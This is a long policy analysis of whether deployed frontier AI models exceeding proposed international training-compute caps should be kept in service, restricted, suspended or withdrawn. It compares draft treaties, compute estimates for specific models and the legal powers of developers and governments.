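# Whether Deployed Frontier AI Models Are Dangerous Enough to Withdraw

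## What the decision is and who could make it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. In November 2026 the newest ones in service included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train such models. This would stop developers from making the next large model, but the models people already use would still exist when the limit took effect, and some of them would have taken more computing power to train than it permits. Someone would then have to decide whether those models stay in service.

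### One model's path from training to public service

One example is Claude Fable 5, which the San Francisco company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Like other large language models, it consists mainly of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn a user's text into a reply. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The developer sets the weights by training the model. In pre-training, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower material, such as human ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and can use tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes these stages in detail.

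Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. A small cluster of chips can therefore reach the same total as a large one if it runs for long enough. In a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. They put the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken the same sixteen chips six years. Frontier developers use thousands of chips at once.

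Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners. The two differ mostly in their safeguards, which are measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as trained refusals, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and checks on who may have access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. No tester found one that opened up a wide range of the blocked abilities, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

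Who can withdraw a deployed model depends mostly on whose computers run it. Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference. For Fable 5, inference happens on machines that Anthropic controls or rents, so the company can end everyone's access by shutting off the service. DeepSeek's V3 is an open-weight model, meaning that the company published its weights. People who have downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware, and DeepSeek cannot recall those copies.

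### What a compute cap would prohibit

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the training compute of new models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers two versions, a limit on total operations and a limit on hardware capacity. Most of the debate concerns total operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run beyond a critical size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. Four of them give figures, with outright bans starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Three of those four also set a lower level above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

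How such a ban affects existing models depends on its wording. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a "training run" as any computation that adjusts a model's weights by a learning method. Answering users' questions doesn't adjust the weights, so a company can keep serving an existing model without breaching the cap, however much compute was used to train it. The draft classes all new training of an older model as post-training and limits it separately to a tenth of the main cap. An above-cap model (an existing model whose training compute exceeds the cap) could therefore stay in service with only modest changes.

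No international cap on training compute is in force. The compute thresholds that governments have written into law or executive orders only trigger duties such as reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, training above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk and requires developers to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. A developer that meets these duties may train a model of any size. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold to trigger reporting, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed a state bill that defined frontier models by their compute.

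Diplomacy does not seem close to producing a cap either. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will was missing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the agenda covers good practice in testing, human control and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. At their November meeting the two presidents reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement, and quotes Trump as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation". The same month, countries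 extended UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons by two years without agreeing on binding rules, after more than a decade of discussion, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. None of these talks was about training limits, so they are weak evidence of how talks on a cap would go. They do suggest that anyone preparing for a cap has time to settle its details, including how to treat existing models.

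### Three answers for the models above the cap

The usual argument for a compute cap is that more compute makes models more capable, and more capable models are more dangerous. A government that accepts this argument and bans new models of a certain size as too dangerous will have to explain why it allows several models of that size to remain in daily use. It may have a good explanation. Scher and colleagues, for example, want a cap because they fear a future system that could destroy humanity, and they did not think the models of August 2025 were anywhere near that capable. The question still needs an answer, and three are available.

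States could exempt every existing model above the cap, which is known as grandfathering. Scher and colleagues choose this option to preserve the benefits of current AI. They also point out that the weights of many such models are already public, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable.

States could instead withdraw them all, following a precedent from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, listed by name. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a limit set below the current maximum, but they don't propose scrapping any models. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a model still exists as a file after it is withdrawn from public service.

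Or states could examine each model and decide on the evidence about it. This option best fits the view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that compute is an imprecise measure of harm, and that a threshold should work as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". States would then use the cap to choose which models to examine, and the test results to decide whether to withdraw them. Examination takes time and skilled people, however, and whoever orders it must also decide whether a model stays available in the meantime. If the review is slow, that interim decision could matter as much as the final one.

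### Non-release, restriction, suspension and withdrawal

When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US government order, headlines described the company as "pulling" and "suspending" the models and the government as "freezing" them, while Anthropic itself used the word "recall". Loose wording does more harm in a decision than in a headline, because the measures these words describe differ in the losses they cause and in how easily they can be undone.

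Non-release means the developer never opens the model to the public. For example, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*, Anthropic held back Mythos 5 because it could find exploitable flaws in software. The public goes without the model's benefits, but no business or hospital system depends on a model that was never released.

Restriction keeps a model available with fewer users, uses or abilities. Fable 5 was restricted from its first day, with its cybersecurity abilities largely blocked. A government can also restrict access by class of user, but this becomes a shutdown if the developer cannot apply the restriction selectively. The June order barred only foreign nationals. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* reports that Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality, so it closed both models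 to everybody.

Suspension temporarily ends access while someone examines or repairs a problem. The June shutdown was a suspension, since Anthropic announced at once that it was working to restore access. Withdrawal ends all outside access with no date set for the model's return. Users cannot tell the two apart on the first day, but in a suspension someone has committed to investigate and to decide by some date whether the model comes back. Without that commitment, delay can turn a suspension into a withdrawal.

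All four measures concern people outside the company. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and unless an order also covers internal use, staff can keep using the model to write code or help build its successor. The June directive covered Anthropic's employees who were foreign nationals, but not its American staff. Continued internal use matters most to people who worry about AI speeding up AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can do a substantial amount of that research, governments must control inference as well as training. Closing a public service would not control inference inside the company, and neither withdrawal nor any of the milder measures requires a developer to delete the weights.

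### Who could decide, and with what powers

The developer has the widest practical power. It can decline to release a model, restrict it, suspend it or withdraw it on its own authority, and if it hosts the model itself, it can act within hours. A person close to Anthropic told The Irish Times that the company received the June directive at 5:21 in the afternoon and had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). A developer has no power over copies of weights it has published, or over its competitors. If it withdraws a model alone, it can expect many of its customers to move to a rival's model of similar ability, which discourages withdrawal and may leave the danger unchanged.

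A national government can compel a developer in its jurisdiction to withdraw a model if it has a law that allows this. Earlier in 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for agencies to inspect frontier models before release but gave them no power to block them, as The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). The Commerce Department then used export controls, the rules on which technology foreigners may obtain, against two models already in service. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as an escalation in the use of such controls. Washington has shown that it can get a deployed model switched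 off, but it used a law about foreign access, which contains no test of whether a model is too dangerous for the public at large. Anthropic objected to the order but said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. The newest federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October on a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Those reports may give it evidence, but requiring them does not give it the power to withdraw a model.

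Other governments have different tools. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to test models before release, so it does this by agreement with their developers. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. China blocks the most capable Western models and generally has its own companies build restrictions into their models before release. A government can close its own market to a foreign model, but it cannot shut the model down elsewhere or keep it running once the developer's home government has stopped it. The EU had secured access to Mythos only in June, after weeks of negotiation, and the American order ended that access within days.

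No treaty body has authority over AI models. The most detailed design comes from Scher and colleagues, who propose an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body beneath it. The technical body could pause a training run that showed worrying abilities, and in an emergency its director could change the compute thresholds for thirty days without the Council's approval. It could also require chips to be turned off whenever inspectors cannot verify what they are doing, which would stop any service running on them. But the draft's articles on training and hardware contain no procedure for taking a particular model out of service. States that wanted one would have to add it to the treaty, or agree on the outcome and leave each government to enforce it at home, much as the United States passed a statute in 1998 to bind its own companies to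 the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The questions in order

Whoever decides will face the same questions, and answering them in order saves work because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, a model below the cap needs no decision under it, and if withdrawing a model would remove almost no danger, there is little need to estimate precisely what its users would lose.

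1. Which deployed models exceed the cap, and how reliably can anyone establish their training compute?
2. Does the reason for the cap apply to models that already exist, or only to the more capable ones that would have followed?
3. How dangerous is each model with its safeguards in place, in its developer's own judgment, and do outside tests and real incidents bear that judgment out?
4. How much of the danger would a withdrawal remove, when other models and downloaded copies remain in use?
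5. What would users and the wider economy lose, and how quickly could they replace it?
6. What legal test should the evidence have to meet, and who should carry the burden of proof?
7. Would a restriction or a suspension achieve most of the benefit at a lower cost?
8. Should one rule settle the matter for every above-cap model, or should each get a decision of its own?

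## Finding out which deployed models a compute cap would cover

Listing the deployed models that a cap would cover requires choosing a cap and comparing it with an estimate of each model's training compute. Both steps are difficult because the caps in published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, and the newest models have no reliable public compute figures.

### What the proposed numbers are for

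The lowest cap comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the cap slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models of that size to be harmless with the training methods of the time, but wanted a margin in case the methods improved. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The draft calls all these numbers guesses that require further study.

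The appendixes to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published by the Future of Life Institute, give an example with a training cap a thousand times higher, 10²⁷ FLOP, and a second limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. Developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Below the cap, Aguirre's requirements depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a model is. Above it, he would prohibit both training and deployment, so being on the list would be enough to take a model out of service unless states agreed otherwise.

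A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP also appears in the literature, but with weaker support. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as the level at which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would prohibit training. However, the latter paper mentions 10²⁵ only as an example of an "initial ceiling", and says that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny.

Some of these caps use the same numbers as thresholds in existing law, but the legal thresholds only trigger duties. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order used 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP compiled for the AI Act therefore shows which developers must give regulators more information and take more care, because lawmakers did not set the threshold to mark models too dangerous to use.

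### Four models and four caps

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, publishes estimates of training compute. The table below compares three of these estimates, and the MIRI draft's figure for DeepSeek-V3, with four possible caps.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁶ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | above | below | below | below |
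| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | above | above | below | below |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | above | above | probably above | below |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | above | above | above | below |

A cap of 10²⁴ covers all four models, 10²⁵ covers three, 10²⁶ covers two and 10²⁷ covers none. Epoch labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure probably lies between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so a cap of 10²⁶ may or may not cover that model.

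The length of the full list varies just as much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. There appears to be no newer count at that level, because Epoch tracks models above 10²³ and 10²⁵ instead. Epoch has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵, plus 22 that it believes are below that threshold but cannot confidently rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted only two publicly available models at the 10²⁶ level in April 2025.

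All these lists have probably grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 if progress was disappointing and 80 in a boom. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from early-2025 trends, so a government could use them to estimate roughly how many reviewers to hire, but not to identify which models to review.

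A count also depends on what the compiler treats as one model. Epoch counts training runs that start from scratch, so it lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a further-trained version of V3, as a single entry. By the same rule, Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, would presumably share an entry. This rule is sensible for measuring compute, but a decision about withdrawal may need to treat such models separately.

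### How outsiders estimate training compute

The best estimates come from what a developer has disclosed. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so total compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens, which comes to just under 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. For GPT-4, Epoch used another method, multiplying the speed of the chips by the length of the training run.

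When a developer discloses neither, Epoch often estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each test, using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the other model's scores. Epoch checked the method on models with known compute, and it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a cap. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have placed it above a cap of 10²⁵.

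Another weakness of compute estimates based on test scores is that they aren't independent evidence of danger. If an analyst infers a model's compute from how well it performs, the model's place on the list adds no information beyond the scores.

Epoch labels only nine of its 33 models "high-precision". Ten are "speculative", and eight of those have no compute estimate. Epoch includes those eight because they outperform models known to be above the threshold, or because their developers had enough hardware to reach it. A single assumption can decide whether a borderline model is included. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. But Epoch listed it at 10²⁵ because it performs better than its predecessor, which used that much.

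Epoch's list has no figure for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are among the models that matter most, because its newest entries date from mid-2025. Data on hardware do not supply the missing figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity available to five leading developers, but each developer divides that capacity among experiments, training and serving its users. Even within research and development, final training runs account for a minority of compute spending, according to a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

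How much this ignorance matters depends on the cap. Epoch already puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models of 2024 above 10²⁵ FLOP, so their flagships of 2026 almost certainly exceed 10²⁴ and very probably 10²⁵. It is hard to say whether they exceed 10²⁷. In Epoch's median projection, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later, but this is an extrapolation from one model and doesn't show how much compute any particular developer used. A government that adopted Aguirre's cap would have to make developers declare the training compute of their existing models. Inspectors could then check the declarations by rerunning parts of the training, one of the audit methods in *How to Catch a GPU*, if the developers had kept the necessary records.

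### Which operations count

A developer needs a definition of training compute before it can state a figure for its model, even if its records are perfect. The MIRI draft defines it as the number of operations in a run that adjusts the model's weights, either converted to a standard number format or counted in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total. Aguirre counts much more, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), the computation used to prepare the data, and the training of any other model that supplied data. He leaves out trial versions that people examined and discarded.

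The difference matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a small model on text from a model that took 5 × 10²⁵. The small model's own training run is under MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but by Aguirre's method its training compute is more than 5 × 10²⁵. Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, raises the same issue on a larger scale because developers may use several models to produce it.

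Aguirre's method reflects ability better, since a distilled model gets much of its ability from the larger one. But it is much harder to apply, because an inspector would have to trace where the training data came from, perhaps through other companies' models. Fine-tuning affects the compute count less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts it at typically less than 1% of the compute for pre-training, so including it would rarely move a model across a cap, however much it changed what the model could do.

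Neither total includes the compute that a model uses when it answers. Many recent models give better answers when they can reason at length or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses more inference. The figures are illustrative, but it is not in dispute that extra inference can make up for less training. A developer can therefore improve a deployed model without changing its place on the list. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing legal threshold imposes any duty based on inference. Aguirre's limit on operations per second is an attempt to cover it.

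### Why a newer model under the cap can outperform an older one above it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of *C* FLOP *t* years from now would achieve what *C* × 3ᵗ FLOP would achieve today. Two years from now, a developer could therefore stay within a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and still match a present-day model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

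DeepSeek-V3 took about a seventh of GPT-4's training compute, according to the estimates in the table. Yet Scher and colleagues placed it near the state of the art in August 2025, more than two years after OpenAI released GPT-4. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.

The rate is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, training with 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP now, which is more than the highest cap anyone in this debate has proposed. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. Their proposed treaty would restrict research on more efficient training, which should slow the trend if states can enforce the restriction.

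The usual remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that a training threshold works only while models below it are not dangerous, so it must be lowered whenever some become dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adjusting the threshold when tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best.

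Lowering the cap makes sense for new training runs, but each reduction would also add older, less efficient models to the list of existing models, while the new models that prompted the reduction could stay below the cap. Suppose states lower the cap from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because developers can now do more with less compute. A model trained three years earlier with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then be above the cap, although it is no more capable than before. States could avoid this by fixing the list on the day the cap takes effect, or by adjusting each model's compute for the year it was trained.

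### Compute as evidence of danger

Those who propose caps treat compute as an indirect measure of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy". Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can calculate the compute in advance. This is a good reason to use compute for models that do not exist yet, but not for deployed models, which testers can examine directly.

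Training compute is still some evidence of how capable a deployed model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* holds that performance generally rises with training compute, with occasional surprising leaps. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. The two positions are compatible if we compare models of the same age and kind. Among language models from one year, a hundredfold difference in compute is a fair sign of which is more capable. But if efficiency triples each year and compute estimates may be off by a factor of two, a gap of less than about twentyfold is weak evidence when the models were released two years apart.

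The kind of model matters because Epoch's list also includes Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which generate video. They may deserve scrutiny for deepfakes, but their training compute is not evidence that they can find software flaws or help someone make a weapon.

MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately below the point where Scher and colleagues expect danger, so exceeding it is hardly evidence that a model is dangerous. Barnett still wrote in August 2026 that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, and he counts as catastrophically dangerous any model that could substantially help to develop such a system. If he is right, no model on the MIRI list at that date was dangerous in the sense that motivates the cap. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would cover a few very large models and give reviewers a better reason to examine them closely, but it would miss a smaller model that had learned most of its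 abilities from one of them. Reviewers working from either list should therefore start with the newest and largest language models, and add any model below the cap that a developer distilled from one above it.

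## Whether a limit on future training says anything about existing models

Whether exceeding a cap is a reason to withdraw a model depends on why states adopted the cap. If they banned large training runs because models of that size had proved harmful, that would be a reason to withdraw every existing model over the cap. But if the concern was that nobody knows what the next large model will be able to do, existing models differ because people can test them to find out.

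### The argument from unpredictability

Ignorance about future models is the main reason Scher and colleagues give for the cap in the MIRI draft. They never set out a full argument for treating existing models differently, but their remarks fit together as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, whether it will have dangerous abilities, so states need to limit something they can measure in advance.
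2. Developers have already trained the existing models, so testers and users can observe what those models do.
3. A precaution against unknown abilities gives no reason to act against a model whose abilities people can observe.
4. Exceeding the cap is therefore not in itself a reason to withdraw an existing model.

The claim about prediction matters because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A limit set too low would deprive the world of some useful models, while one set too high might let a developer train a system that nobody can stop. Scher and colleagues think humanity would get no second attempt, so they want a conservative limit. Most of that reasoning doesn't apply to a model that has been answering questions for a year, because people already know that switching it on didn't end in disaster, though it may be harmful in other ways.

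The cap also covers models whose abilities are fairly predictable. If a company repeated DeepSeek-V3's training with the same data and methods, it would get a model much like DeepSeek-V3. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still forbid this, just as it would forbid training at a new scale. States would accept this because a simple cap is easier to enforce, but it confirms that exceeding the cap is poor evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

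The argument depends on why states want the cap, and they may have several reasons. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that escape human control, but they add that a halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and international instability, and that others might support it for those reasons. If a government joined because it feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, its reason could also apply to a deployed model that was good enough at attacking computers. Reviewers should therefore check what purpose the agreement states. The preamble to the MIRI draft is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and no deployed model fits that description.

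Some existing models have hardly been used, so people have had little chance to observe them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to only a small number of partners, and a developer might finish training a model the week before a treaty took effect. Tests can only partly make up for a short record of use. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and note that rewording a test's prompts can change the results significantly.

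A model can also become more capable after its developer stops training it. Scher and colleagues recognise that someone might discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at a critical task. Giving it better tools or more time to reason can have the same effect. A year of harmless use is therefore weaker evidence about what people could do with a model next year than about what they have done with it so far.

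With these qualifications, the argument shows that exceeding the cap on training operations is not in itself a good reason to withdraw a model. It doesn't show that the model is safe, and evidence of danger from tests or incidents would count against it as much as against any other model.

### How the MIRI draft treats existing models

The November 2025 MIRI draft covers existing models more fully than any other proposed agreement discussed here. Three of its provisions together effectively exempt these models, although the draft never exempts them by name.

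Article II(7) counts any further training of an older model as post-training. Without that rule, a company could resume pre-training an old model for another year and claim to be finishing earlier work. Article IV bans any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. The notes to Article VII say there are legitimate reasons to use chips for existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT.

The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is tight for a large model. It would let a developer train Llama 3.1-405B on about 41 billion more tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 0.3% of the 15 trillion tokens its original training used, but ample for correcting a fault or strengthening refusals. The treaty's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe.

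The draft limit has two gaps. It applies to each run and sets no total for a model, so a developer could carry out many small runs in succession. The draft also does not require inspectors to monitor groups of sixteen or fewer H100 chips. By the draft's own figures, sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model could therefore modify it up to the limit, and somewhat beyond, on unmonitored hardware.

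The post-training limit matters because, if states exempted existing models without limiting further training, developers could use those models to get around the training cap. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier ability while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model that has already been trained, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The MIRI draft restricts the techniques that involve more training, but not the use of extra inference.

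The most practical reason Scher and colleagues give for leaving existing services alone is that a ban on using published weights could not be enforced, whereas inspectors have some chance of detecting large changes to them. This is a good reason not to ban DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are published, but it doesn't apply to a hosted model such as Claude Fable 5. A government could switch off every hosted model above the cap and accept that the open ones would remain in use.

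The exemption preserves the benefits of current models and also makes inspection easier. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can much more easily tell whether chips are training a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. With 2025 methods, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could allow inference and prevent training by requiring slow cables. A treaty that permitted some uses of existing models and forbade others would need much more intrusive monitoring.

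Other parts of the text limit the exemption. Article I forbids states to deploy superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That ban has no exception for older systems, so it would apply to an existing model if tests showed that the model had this ability.

Under Article XV, a state leaving the agreement must give a year's notice and, during that year, help ensure that it will be unable to deploy dangerous AI systems. The article counts "systems above the Agreement thresholds" among these. The wording may be loose, but taken literally, it means that a member may keep running a model above the thresholds, while a state that leaves must lose the ability to run the same model. This difference makes sense if the danger lies in what a state without inspectors might do with its chips. The wording is hard to reconcile with the view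 that exceeding the thresholds implies nothing about an existing model, and negotiators who hold that view should change it.

The draft also lacks a procedure for reassessing a particular model. Article XIII lets the technical body require tests of models that developers train or post-train under the agreement, so the article doesn't cover an old model that nobody has modified. If the body learned that a new prompting method had made such a model dangerous, it could revise the compute thresholds or the list of restricted research, but neither change would stop anyone from using the model.

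### What other proposals would do with existing models

The proposed 2023 treaty for a global compute cap, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, goes much further. Its parties would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. It has no exception for systems that already existed. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took about twenty times that much compute by Epoch AI's estimate, so the treaty as written would have required its withdrawal.

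This comes closest to proposing blanket withdrawal, but only because Miotti and Wasil word the prohibition in general terms. They don't argue for withdrawal separately, set a timetable for closing services, or provide for people who depend on them. They mention cutting off access to a model only as an example of an emergency measure to stop a dangerous one from spreading. A negotiator who copied the prohibition without noticing how broad it is would have agreed to withdraw dozens of models.

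Aguirre's ban on deployment above 10²⁷ FLOP has a similar effect on paper, though it covered few models, if any, when he wrote it. The newest flagship models may have crossed that level since. If so, a rule that began as a limit on future systems would now require the withdrawal of existing ones. Any ban on deployment above a fixed level will eventually cover existing models if states take long enough to adopt it.

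Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which public AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause its development. The recommendations do not mention deployed models. An institute could presumably audit a deployed model above the threshold, but pausing the development of a finished model would not affect its users. To cover existing models, the treaty would need a power to suspend or restrict a service.

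The same review describes a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI that combines a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with other measures, including whether developers expect a model to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Further development or deployment would depend on the results of evaluations. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models have long surpassed it. If applied to models already in service, such a test would cover nearly every current flagship, and whether each could stay in service would depend on its evaluation results.

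Miotti also founded the campaign group ControlAI. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2025 proposal by him and colleagues includes licences for developers or users and kill switches for chips. A government could use either against an existing model. However, the comparison classes both as ways to prevent chips from being used to break an agreement, so they would apply only if the agreement prohibited running that model.

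Some proposals would also move the cap over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has called for a cap on training compute that falls as methods improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to raise the cap in steps once the danger has passed, until it no longer restricts training. If models had to fall under the current cap to stay in service, Yudkowsky's schedule would remove older models that had not changed, and Finke's would bring back withdrawn models without anyone examining them. States can avoid both results by keeping the decision about existing models separate from the cap, as the MIRI draft does.

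### Whether existing models can already automate AI research

The exemption in the MIRI draft depends on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues also want controls on inference once a model can substantially automate AI development or could cause a catastrophe just by running. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. That cautious judgment covered only the models that existed then, so a government deciding in late 2026 cannot rely on it without assessing newer models.

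Automated research could make the cap ineffective. Training efficiency is usually estimated to triple each year, so it improves ninefold in two years. If AI doubled that pace, it would improve 81-fold in the same two years. A training run within a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, nearly four times GPT-4's training compute. The draft's restrictions on research would also be harder to enforce, because a secret project that used a model to do the research would need fewer researchers and be harder to find.

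The evidence on this has changed a great deal since August 2025. According to an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic was measuring its own product and used its own models to make the ratings, but even if the index is off by a wide margin, the rise over six months is large.

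Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with Claude leading about a quarter of the work. Suppose the index measures shares of total effort, and that Claude did its 26% instantly. People would still need as long as before for the other 74%, so the whole would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead and can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be smaller, because people have to check what Claude produces.

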